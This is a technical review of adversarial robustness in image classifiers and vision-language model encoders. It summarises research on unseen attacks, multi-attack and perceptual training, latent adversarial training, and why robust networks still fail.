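The eight unseen attacks all use ordinary PGD to choose their settings, so a better search might lower DINOv2's score on them too, though nobody seems to have tried this. If the score did drop, the adversarially trained ViT-base, at 25.8%, could be the more robust model. ConvNeXt-V2-large's score on the unseen attacks is less suspect, since ordinary PGD already reduces its score on small pixel changes to zero.

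On smaller datasets, some training methods designed to protect against a wider range of attacks scored best. On CIFAR-10, a method that learns which noise to train on scored 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for L<sub>∞</sub> training. On ImageNet-100, training against changes limited by an estimate of what people notice, with an added penalty, scored 29.5%, compared with 25.0% for L<sub>2</sub> training. But ordinary L<sub>∞</sub> training on CIFAR-10 enlarged with a very large number of generated images reached 51.5%, about the same as the method that learns its noise.

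### Do the altered pictures still show the same thing?

Covering a photograph with snow or distorting it could change what it shows. If people can no longer see a dog in the photograph, a model that misses it hasn't made a meaningful error, so the image isn't a fooling input. Small pixel changes rarely cause this problem, but it is a serious objection to newer attacks like these.

In 2019 the researchers chose the largest attack sizes by looking at the results and keeping the range in which people could still recognise the pictures. The 2023 paper used a proper test, in which paid raters chose the right label for each picture from several options or marked it as too corrupted. Four raters judged each picture, and the majority answer counted.

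| Pictures shown to people | Right answers | Too corrupted or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Polygons | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| Elastic warping | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Shifted colour bars | 80.2% | 16.0% |

Across all eight attacks, people were right about 91% of the time. On seven of them, they lost between two and about five points, so the objection can explain only a small part of the models' errors. The objection is stronger for the shifted colour bars, where people failed on a fifth of the pictures. But dropping that attack from the benchmark would hardly change the models' averages. DINOv2, for example, would score 29.1% instead of 27.7%.

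People had an easier task than the models because they chose from a short list instead of a thousand labels, so it is fairer to compare how much each lost from its own starting point. People lost about four points and DINOv2 lost 58.

OpenAI points out that an attack uses its full budget only when necessary, so the same attack distorts a picture much more against a strong defence. Pictures made to fool a well-defended network may therefore be harder for people than those made to fool a weak one. This would matter more if models came close to human accuracy.

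### Stickers and eyeglass frames

Every attack described so far alters an image file. Someone who wants to fool a camera has to alter the scene, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign or wearing glasses with a pattern printed on the frames. OpenAI named both as attacks that might still fool a defended model.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020) found in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* that standard adversarial training gave little protection against adversarial stickers or glasses. This is because training with a budget of 8/255 changes no pixel by more than about 3% of its range, whereas a sticker changes far fewer pixels but can turn a white one black.

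The researchers then trained networks on a different attack, which places a small rectangle on the picture and fills it with the most harmful pattern it can find. This training helped against both stickers and eyeglass frames, although neither was in the training data.

The training did transfer to new attacks, since glasses aren't rectangles, but those attacks closely resembled the training attack. All three completely replace a small area of the picture and leave the rest unchanged. The transfer that Rusak and colleagues found from Gaussian to uniform noise fits the same pattern. For a developer, training on the type of change an attacker will make seems to matter more than training on the exact object the attacker will use.

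### Vision-language models with robust encoders

A VLM processes images only through its image encoder, so an attack that fools the encoder can mislead the whole model. Two papers from 2025 describe VLMs whose encoders underwent large-scale adversarial training.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains a CLIP model from scratch on adversarially altered web images, rather than adversarially fine-tuning an ordinary CLIP. The researchers then kept attacking the images while training a LLaVA model to answer questions about them. Compared with earlier defences, robustness improved by about 30% in captioning and 20% in question answering. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) uses less compute by building its VLM on image classifiers that other researchers had already trained adversarially on very large datasets, and training the language part to work with them. The resulting model was about twice as robust as earlier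 models in captioning and one and a half times as robust in question answering.

In both cases, the captioning and question-answering tests were new mainly in the task. The encoder had learned to resist small pixel changes, and the attacks again made small pixel changes, this time to spoil a caption or an answer. The results are useful evidence about transfer to new tasks, since a defence learned on labels or captions could easily have failed on questions, but they don't show whether the defence works against unseen attack families.

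*Robust-LLaVA* also covers jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce harmful text it would normally refuse to write, and reports an improvement of more than 10%. These tests are further from the training because the attacker wants harmful text rather than a wrong label. But when the attacker does this by adjusting pixels, the change to the image is still of a type used in training.

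The ImageNet-UA results for image classifiers are a rough guide to how a robust encoder would perform on other attacks. The adversarially trained ViT-base had 57.1% accuracy under the small pixel changes it was trained on, and averaged 25.8% under the eight attacks it wasn't trained on. The encoders in the newer VLMs were trained on far more data, which may narrow that gap, but a Müller-Lyer figure differs more from a small pixel change than any of those eight attacks does.

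## Training on several attacks or on a perceptual distance

Developers may not train on ImageNet-UA's eight test attacks, but someone protecting a real product can train on every attack they know of. A network trained this way resists each of those attacks fairly well, though usually less well than a network trained on that attack alone. An attack left out of training can still fool it. Researchers have therefore also tried training networks to resist any change that people would barely notice, and updating a network whenever a new attack appears.

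### Training on two attacks at once

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proposed two ways to train on a list of attacks. Both run every attack on each training picture. The "max" method then trains only on the altered version with the highest loss, while the "average" method trains on all the versions and averages their losses.

They tried both methods on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of pixel change. The L<sub>∞</sub> budget was 4/255, and the L<sub>1</sub> budget was enough to turn almost eight of a picture's 3,072 pixel values from black to white. The table's last column gives the *union accuracy*, the share of pictures that a network gets right whichever of the two attacks is used.

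| Training | Unaltered | L<sub>∞</sub> | L<sub>1</sub> | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L<sub>∞</sub> only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L<sub>1</sub> only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The network trained with the max method had a union accuracy eight points higher than the better of the two single-attack networks. But it did 5.3 points worse against L<sub>∞</sub> changes than the network trained only on L<sub>∞</sub>, and 3.7 points worse against L<sub>1</sub> changes than the network trained only on L<sub>1</sub>. A network that matched each of them on its own attack could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%.

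Results were similar when the two attacks were L<sub>∞</sub> changes and small rotations and shifts of the picture. The L<sub>∞</sub> specialist had a union accuracy of 8.7%, and the max method reached 65.7%. An attacker can also use both attacks on the same picture, with a smaller rotation and a smaller pixel change. This cut the max network's accuracy to 56.0%, although it had trained on both attacks.

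On MNIST, the max method's union accuracy for L<sub>∞</sub>, L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> changes was only 52.4%, although the weakest of the three specialists scored 71.8% against the attack it was trained on. Tramèr and Boneh trace part of this failure to gradient masking. A network trained on L<sub>∞</sub> changes of up to 0.3 learns to ignore any pixel darker than 0.3, so an L<sub>∞</sub> attack can't make a black background pixel matter. An L<sub>2</sub> attack can brighten a few pixels past 0.3, but the gradient for those pixels is zero until they get there, so PGD, which follows the gradient, doesn't brighten them. The L<sub>∞</sub> specialist scored 78.1% under L<sub>2</sub> PGD, higher than the L<sub>2</sub> specialist's 74.7%, but only 14.0% under an attack that doesn't use gradients.

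The networks trained on all three attacks also learned masking. Athalye and colleagues had seen no sign of masking in PGD training when they tested it on one kind of change, but on this dataset, adding more PGD attacks to the training brought it back.

### Why robustness to one attack can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for a certain simple kind of data, no classifier can resist both L<sub>∞</sub> and L<sub>1</sub> changes. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers that give clues to it:

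- x<sub>0</sub> is a strong clue. It equals y with a fixed probability, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
- x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>d</sub> are weak clues. Each is yη plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues and η is 0.03. One weak clue alone is barely better than a coin toss, but the sign of their sum gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. The L<sub>∞</sub> attacker may change every number by up to 2η, or 0.06. The L<sub>1</sub> attacker may make changes that add up to 2. The proof then goes as follows:

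1. Take an example with label +1. The L<sub>∞</sub> attacker lowers every weak clue by 0.06, which moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak clues now look exactly like those of a −1 example, while the strong clue still points to +1.
2. Take an example with label −1. The L<sub>1</sub> attacker spends the whole budget on reversing x<sub>0</sub>. The strong clue now points to +1, and the weak clues still point to −1.
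3. The two altered examples follow the same probability distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. Their right labels are opposite, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.
4. The same holds with the labels swapped. A classifier's accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and their average is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

A classifier that uses only x<sub>0</sub>, for instance, is right 95% of the time against the first attack and 5% of the time against the second. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for L<sub>∞</sub> changes and rotations, where the rotation attack hides the strong clue by moving it among the weak ones.

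The argument assumes that the data contain only two kinds of clue and that each attacker can completely reverse one of them. The proof would fail if the L<sub>∞</sub> attacker had half the budget, because it could then erase the weak clues but not reverse them. It would also fail if the data contained a third clue that neither attacker could change. Tramèr and Boneh say that a trade-off in data this simple need not be inevitable for real images. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that photographs contain some clues that survive both attacks, because a union accuracy of 61.1% is far above the 10% expected from guessing. The theorem explains how a trade-off can arise, but experiments are needed to measure how large it is for photographs.

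### Sixteen defences against 180 attacks

Later methods for combining attacks are hard to compare because each paper tests a different set of attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares its method, MSD, with Tramèr and Boneh's networks at their perturbation budgets, but notes that the older networks' scores might fall if the attacks restarted from more random points. *S2O* (2026) extends an existing multi-attack method with a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, and reports the best union accuracy so far against L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub> and L<sub>∞</sub> changes on CIFAR-10.

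Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested each of 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack, including pixel changes, warps, colour shifts and JPEG changes, at 20 strengths each. None of the networks had trained on all nine types. The score for each attack, which is similar to UAR, is the network's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack.

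The best network averaged 67.76 over the 180 attacks. It was trained on L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub> and L<sub>∞</sub> changes, using extra data and a method that learns which noise to add. But when networks were scored by their lowest ratio on any attack, the best score was only 3.30. Every network did worse than random guessing under at least one attack.

The lowest of 180 scores is a harsh measure because a single bad result decides it, but it is relevant to security because an attacker needs only one method that works. Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to resist. On elastic warping, for example, no network averaged more than 38.48.

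More training pictures helped about as much as more attacks. A network trained only on L<sub>2</sub> changes, but with a million synthetic pictures, scored 65.44 on average, while the leading method, trained on three kinds of change, scored 63.54 without its extra data. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues found that extra pictures improved the average score but barely changed the lowest one.

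### Measuring changes as people see them

The two networks with the highest worst-case scores in MultiRobustBench were trained on a perceptual distance instead of a list of attacks. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) introduced this approach because pixel measures assign very different sizes to changes that people find equally noticeable. For example, bending a picture slightly can change many pixel values a lot, though a person hardly sees it. An L<sub>2</sub> budget large enough to include such bends would also include very heavy noise.

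They used a measure called LPIPS, which compares two pictures inside a neural network:

1. Run both pictures through the network and record the values it computes at every layer.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of values to a length of one. Then divide by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
3. Join everything into one long list, φ(x), for each picture. The distance between the pictures is d(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = ‖φ(x<sub>1</sub>) − φ(x<sub>2</sub>)‖<sub>2</sub>.

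To check this measure against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people two pictures in a row, each for one second, and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers for seven types of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each attack, computed with the older network AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses Mądry and colleagues' min-max formula but replaces the pixel limit with d(x̃, x) ≤ ε, where x̃ is the altered picture. The attack used in training maximises

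loss(x̃) − λ · max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε)

The second term is zero while the picture stays within the budget and grows as the picture moves beyond it. The distance can be computed with either AlexNet or the network being trained.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT on ImageNet-100 against five attacks: L<sub>∞</sub>, L<sub>2</sub> and JPEG changes, a colour attack called ReColorAdv, and StAdv, which bends a picture by moving its pixels short distances. The union column covers all five. The last column gives results for a strong attack that searches within the limit on perceptual distance.

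| Training | Unaltered | Average, unseen attacks | Union of five | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L<sub>∞</sub> | 81.7% | 11.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L<sub>2</sub> | 75.3% | 31.5% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| All five, one chosen at random each step | 78.6% | – | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 46.4% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT more than doubled the best union accuracy without training on any of the five attacks. Models trained on one attack were still better against that attack. For instance, training on JPEG changes gave 74.8% accuracy against them, compared with 53.0% for PAT.

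The random mixture did badly on ImageNet-100, where the max method required too much computation to try. On CIFAR-10, with four attacks, the max method reached a union accuracy of 21.4%. PAT reached 21.9% when it computed the distance with its own network and 27.8% with AlexNet. However, the AlexNet version got only 71.6% of unaltered pictures right, while the max method got 84.0%. Laidlaw and colleagues report that PAT took a quarter of the max method's training time, perhaps its clearest advantage here.

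The unseen attacks may not have been entirely new to networks trained with PAT. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every picture vulnerable to L<sub>2</sub> changes or StAdv was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. The perceptual budget therefore seems to cover most of what those attacks can do, so the network had already trained on similar changes. This helps developers, who need to choose only one budget, but it is weaker evidence that robustness transfers to something truly different.

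Including these changes in training also didn't make the network robust to all of them. The strong perceptual search fooled the PAT-trained network on nearly every ImageNet-100 picture, although its accuracy was still 29.2% against a different one.

The budget excludes obvious changes, such as a sticker or the arrowheads that turn two plain lines into a Müller-Lyer figure. ImageNet-UA also includes changes that are easy to see, such as snow and polygons, and on it PAT with an added penalty beat ordinary L<sub>2</sub> training by only 4.5 points.

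### Keeping a network's features still

That penalty comes from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022). In it, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal asked how much worse a network can do when an attacker goes beyond the changes used in training. They call the set of training changes the source, S, and the attacker's set the target, T. They define T to contain everything in S and more, so an unseen attacker is strictly stronger than the one in training.

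They divide the network into a part h, which turns a picture into a list of features, and a part g, which turns the features into an answer. The *variation* of h under a set of changes N is the greatest distance between the features of any two altered versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures:

V(h, N) = average over x of max<sub>x₁, x₂ in N(x)</sub> ‖h(x<sub>1</sub>) − h(x<sub>2</sub>)‖<sub>2</sub>

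If L<sub>S</sub> and L<sub>T</sub> are the average worst-case losses under the two sets, then

L<sub>T</sub> − L<sub>S</sub> ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here σ is the most that g's output can change per unit of change in the features, and ρ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the output. In words, the extra loss from an unseen attack is at most the variation of the features under that attack multiplied by how strongly the rest of the network and the loss can respond to a change in the features.

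This holds because the most harmful version of a picture in T and the most harmful one in S both belong to T, so the distance between their features is at most the variation. Their outputs differ by at most σ times that distance, and their losses by at most ρ times the difference in output. With invented values of 0.4 for the variation, 1.5 for σ and 1 for ρ, the loss could rise by at most 0.6.

A developer doesn't know T, however, and can only measure variation under S. The bound is useful in training only if small variation under S guarantees fairly small variation under T. Dai and colleagues proved this for linear feature extractors and changes limited by measures such as L<sub>2</sub> and L<sub>∞</sub>. They have only measurements for neural networks. In 315 saved versions of ResNet-18, variation under a larger or combined pixel budget, plotted against variation under S, always stayed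 below a straight line with a fairly small slope. They didn't measure this for warps or colour changes, and they acknowledge that the bound can be too loose to predict the actual loss.

The penalty adds λ times the variation under S to the adversarial training loss. The table shows its effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In the last two columns, the attacker can also use the attack from training.

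| Training | Unaltered | Trained attack | StAdv | Union of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L<sub>2</sub> | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| L<sub>2</sub> with penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| L<sub>∞</sub> | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L<sub>∞</sub> with penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

The penalty made both networks much more robust to StAdv, which neither had trained on, without weakening them against the attack each had trained on. However, both became less accurate on unaltered pictures. The L<sub>∞</sub> network classified about 1,010 more of the 10,000 test pictures correctly no matter which attack was used, but it misclassified about 990 more unaltered ones. For a product that attackers rarely target, that loss would outweigh the gain. The L<sub>2</sub> network did better, with about 1,140 more pictures classified correctly under every attack and 330 more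 unaltered ones misclassified.

The penalty worked best with perceptual training. At a perceptual budget of 0.5, it raised PAT's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.1% to 24.9%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Accuracy against L<sub>∞</sub> changes dropped by about seven points. At a budget of 1, the penalty barely changed union accuracy but raised accuracy under the strong perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8%.

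### Attacking a hidden layer

Mintun and colleagues found that training on one image distortion tends to help with another when the two have similar effects on a network's internal features. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tested a more direct approach, altering those features during training instead of the picture. If f(x) is the list of values that a chosen layer computes for a picture x, the method is ordinary adversarial training with the change δ, of size at most ε, added to f(x) instead of x.

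This training alters features inside the network, in the hope that many different image changes, including ones nobody has thought of, disturb the later layers in similar ways. Nobody expects a real attacker to change these features directly. Some of the altered features don't correspond to any possible picture, so the network also trains on cases that can never occur.

For their image experiment, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for one epoch while altering its features near the end of the network. They tested it on 18 attacks from the ImageNet-UA paper, none of which had appeared in training. They compared many versions of each method, because a larger ε usually increases robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy. The best trade-offs all came from latent training. The area under the curve of best trade-offs grew 68% more with latent training than with training on attacks on the image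 itself. Random changes to the same layer also did worse, so searching for harmful changes seems to matter.

Most of the networks that Casper and colleagues trained on pixel attacks became less robust to the 18 attacks than they were before fine-tuning. Kaufmann and colleagues, however, found that such training improved a ResNet-50's accuracy under all eight of their test attacks. Casper and colleagues see no contradiction, since some of their own runs improved too. One epoch of fine-tuning is also very different from full adversarial training, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

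Latent training needs more tuning than ordinary adversarial training. Its results depend heavily on the choice of layer, and ε is hard to choose because the size of a change to hidden activations has no obvious meaning. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and picked one that gave high accuracy both with and without attacks. If the 18 test attacks guided that choice, the reported advantage is somewhat overstated.

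### Learning new attacks one after another

A developer who can't anticipate an attack can still fine-tune the network once the attack is known. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured how much protection against earlier attacks remains after such fine-tuning. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on L<sub>2</sub> changes for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs on each of three further attacks in turn. Each row of the table shows the same network after one more stage of training.

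| Latest training | L<sub>2</sub> | StAdv | L<sub>∞</sub> | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L<sub>2</sub> | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| L<sub>∞</sub> | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| ReColorAdv | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% |

Fine-tuning on StAdv lowered the network's accuracy against L<sub>2</sub> changes by 24 points. Fine-tuning on L<sub>∞</sub> changes restored that accuracy, presumably because L<sub>2</sub> and L<sub>∞</sub> attacks both alter pixels slightly, but lowered accuracy against StAdv by 43 points. By the end, the network had lost almost all the robustness it had gained against StAdv, and its union accuracy over the four attacks was 2.5%. The fooling set clearly shifted, since each update protected the network against the latest attack but made it vulnerable again to an earlier one. Similarly, BLIP-2 became worse at recognising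 plain animals after training on hidden ones.

Dai and colleagues reduced the forgetting, but did not stop it, by penalizing how far an attack can move the network's output from its output for the unaltered picture. The variation penalty is similar but compares two altered versions. With Dai's penalty at every stage, StAdv training lowered accuracy against L<sub>2</sub> changes by 8 points instead of 24, and L<sub>∞</sub> training lowered accuracy against StAdv by 14 points instead of 43. Accuracy against StAdv then fell another 22 points during the last stage.

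Continuing to train on the old attacks worked better. One version, called replay in the table below, picks one known attack for each batch of pictures, favouring attacks that currently cause the most errors. The times in the table are totals for all stages.

| Method | Unaltered | Union of four attacks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.4% | 2.5% | 16 hours |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 90.5% | 19.2% | 28 hours |
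| Replay | 86.6% | 29.4% | 16 hours |
| Replay, with penalty | 87.6% | 34.9% | 27 hours |
| Max method at each update | 83.6% | 36.0% | 27 hours |
| Max method from scratch on all four | 84.3% | 37.4% | 61 hours |

Replay with the penalty came within three points of training from scratch in less than half the time. But updating with the plain max method took about as long and had slightly higher union accuracy. The penalised version's main advantages are that it is four points more accurate on unaltered pictures and its updates are shorter, since most of its extra time goes into the first stage, before any new attack appears. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than fine-tuning.

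The penalty also gave some protection before the network was trained on the new attacks. After the first stage, which used only L<sub>2</sub> changes, it raised accuracy against StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2% and against ReColorAdv from 44.9% to 65.5%. In a broader test of 12 attacks, including the eight from ImageNet-UA, a weaker penalty raised average accuracy only from 44.3% to 48.9%, and the network classified just 5.9% of the pictures correctly under all 12.

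## What still fools an adversarially trained model

Even the best adversarially trained networks misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 photographs when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Some of those altered pictures also mislead people, so they aren't really the network's errors. But with larger changes, or images that start from noise, the same networks confidently label a very large number of pictures in which people see something else or nothing.

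### Counting the directions that lead to an error

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts the independent directions in which fooling images lie around MNIST digits, since nobody can count all the images themselves. A direction is one way of changing all the pixels together, and an image with 784 pixels has 784 directions at right angles to each other. If only one direction led to an error, the fooling images would lie along a line. If 25 do, and mixtures of the 25 do too, the images fill a 25-dimensional region, which is much more likely to overlap with the region that fools another network.

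The method starts from the gradient g of the network's loss. A step of length ε straight along the gradient raises the loss by about ε‖g‖. Suppose an error requires a rise of γ. A step in another direction raises the loss by less, depending on how closely it lines up with the gradient, so its alignment must be at least α = γ ÷ (ε‖g‖), where 1 is perfect alignment. For directions at right angles, the squares of these alignments can't add up to more than 1. The largest number of directions that all reach α is therefore

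k = 1 ÷ α² = (ε‖g‖ ÷ γ)²

rounded down, and never more than the number of pixels. If a step along the gradient would raise the loss by five times the necessary amount, α is 0.2 and k is 25. Since the loss of a real network doesn't rise in a straight line, the researchers then tried each direction to see whether it caused an error.

A simple fully connected network had 44 such directions per digit on average, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable digits. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, had about 15 directions, two of which also fooled another network.

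Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far early adversarial training had moved the boundary between right and wrong answers. An ordinary network's boundary was 1.64 away from the digit in the direction of an attack. On average, a second ordinary network's boundary differed from the first's by 0.32, and an adversarially trained network's differed by only 0.63. The attack moved each digit by 5, far enough to cross all three boundaries. The training had mostly made the errors harder to find with a gradient, as one-step training did on ImageNet. These measurements were made before training against PGD produced the first lasting gains.

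### How much of image space a network calls a cat

A newer measurement covers networks trained with the better methods. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from an ordinary one to some of the most robust. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident in a class such as "cat". After repeating this many times, they calculated how many dimensions the resulting images spread over:

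d = (λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> + …)² ÷ (λ<sub>1</sub>² + λ<sub>2</sub>² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the images along one direction. Three equal variances give d = 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give d = 36 ÷ 18 = 2, because most of the spread is along the first direction.

| Images | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 | Dimensions, out of 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled by an ordinary network | 0% | about 3,060 |
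| Confidently labelled by a network with fast one-step training | 43% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| Confidently labelled by the most robust networks | above 70% | about 250 |
| Real photographs of one class | – | about 10 |

In networks with higher robust accuracy, the confident images spread over fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues found the same trend on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50's confident images spread over more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. The training attacks only altered photographs slightly, while the searches here began from noise, so this is some evidence that adversarial training shrinks the set of fooling images even beyond the kind it trains on. Nearly all the images still looked like noise to people, but a few from the most robust networks, labelled "horse", "dog" or "deer", did resemble the animal.

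The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about real photographs, but robust ones are only 60% to 70% confident, so a 90% threshold is much harder for them to reach. The ordinary network's figure also partly reflects how the search worked. Almost any noise image was already very close to one that the network confidently classified as a cat, so the search barely changed its starting images, and random noise naturally spreads over nearly all 3,072 dimensions. That closeness explains why the network is so easy to attack, but it doesn't measure the volume of images that fool it. Salvatore and colleagues infer that the robust networks still accept exponentially more images than people do. This is plausible given the gap between 250 and 10 dimensions, but the data can't show how many fooling images the training removed.

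### Useful patterns that people cannot see

One explanation for why ordinary networks are so easy to fool is that they learn patterns that really do predict the label but that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call these *non-robust features*. A feature f is any number that a network can compute from an image x, such as how furry the object looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

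average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the most harmful change within the budget to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails this second test.

Their main experiment tested whether such features are enough to learn from:

1. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose a new label, such as "cat".
2. Alter the photograph very slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
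3. Put the altered photograph in a new training set under the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on this set alone, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test | Test on nine broad ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
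| Altered photographs, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the most convincing because the visible content in those images always pointed to the wrong answer. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. The network could only do well on real photographs by learning the nearly invisible changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs.

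This account predicts whether retraining will shrink the set of images that fool a model or shift it to different images. Training on a few fooling images with corrected labels shouldn't help much, because the pattern behind them is still useful on the rest of the training data. Adversarial training should work better, because the attack reverses the pattern at every step until it no longer helps the model. Fewer images should then fool the model, as long as the pixel changes are no larger than those used in training. But a pattern that survives small pixel changes and fails when the picture is warped would still be useful in training, so errors on warped pictures should remain or even increase. Accuracy on ordinary photographs should also fall, because the model has given up useful information. Experiments with adversarial training have found all of these effects, although other explanations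 could account for some of them.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes by training four more copies of each network from different random starting values. If an altered image also changes the copies' answers, it probably exploits a pattern in the data. If it fools only the network under attack, they call it an *adversarial bug*, a flaw of that particular network. Bugs are easier to undo than ordinary adversarial examples. When the researchers slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured images designed to fool the attacked network but not the copies, about 86% went back to their original label, compared with about 5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

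Adversarial training seems to help against attacks that exploit either bugs or patterns in the data. It protected the CIFAR-10 network against bugs at small budgets, and attacks began to rely mostly on patterns in the data only when changes reached about 32/255, four times the usual budget. Changes that large can alter what people see, so some of these patterns may be visible to people.

Training on a fixed dataset produced much less robustness than adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues had built a dataset meant to contain only the features that a robust network uses, and ordinary training on it produced some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network correctly classified 2.0% of images attacked at 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They found that the dataset still contained non-robust features.

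Researchers also disagree about how real non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful to models that learn without labelled examples. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes unaltered photographs on which these features mislead ordinary networks but robust networks give the right answer. Adversarial training therefore corrects some errors on ordinary photographs, though it usually introduces more than it corrects.

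### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people ignore, but it doesn't directly stop the network from ignoring changes that people notice. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested for this problem using *model metamers*, images that differ from a natural photograph but produce almost the same values inside a network. To make one, they recorded a photograph's values at a chosen layer, then adjusted random noise until it produced the same values there. Every later layer then matches too, so the network gives both images the same label.

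If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should be able to name the object in the metamer. About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. For ten networks without adversarial training, metamers from early layers were easy to recognise, but those from the last layers mostly looked like noise, and people did little better than chance. Training the networks to rely on shape instead of texture didn't help.

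Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable to people in all five image networks tested, while training on random changes of the same size did not. But people still couldn't fully recognise the metamers from late layers, even though they had only 16 answers to choose from.

Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how often people recognised the metamers was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often. High robust accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network will classify noise as an object.

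Many of the remaining failures seem to be specific to one network. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised a metamer more often when other networks did too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers made for several networks at once can look natural and recognisable, even for late layers, while those made for one network stay unrecognisable. If the unrecognisable metamers depend on one network's quirks, retraining would probably replace many of them with others.

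### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Noise is an unusual test because it contains no object to recognise. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, instead used pictures that people could classify. They searched for images that two of four highly robust ImageNet networks confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". An image generator drew the pictures, and an evolutionary search adjusted its inputs. The search didn't use gradients, so gradient masking couldn't stop it from finding errors.

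Sixty people judged the 1,008 resulting images by choosing between the two networks' labels. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time. It matched each network's label only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made with that network.

In the second result, the average over the four networks had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two networks being compared agrees with any choice a person makes. The experiment still shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, and that a search could find pictures that people agreed about but a robust network confidently got wrong.

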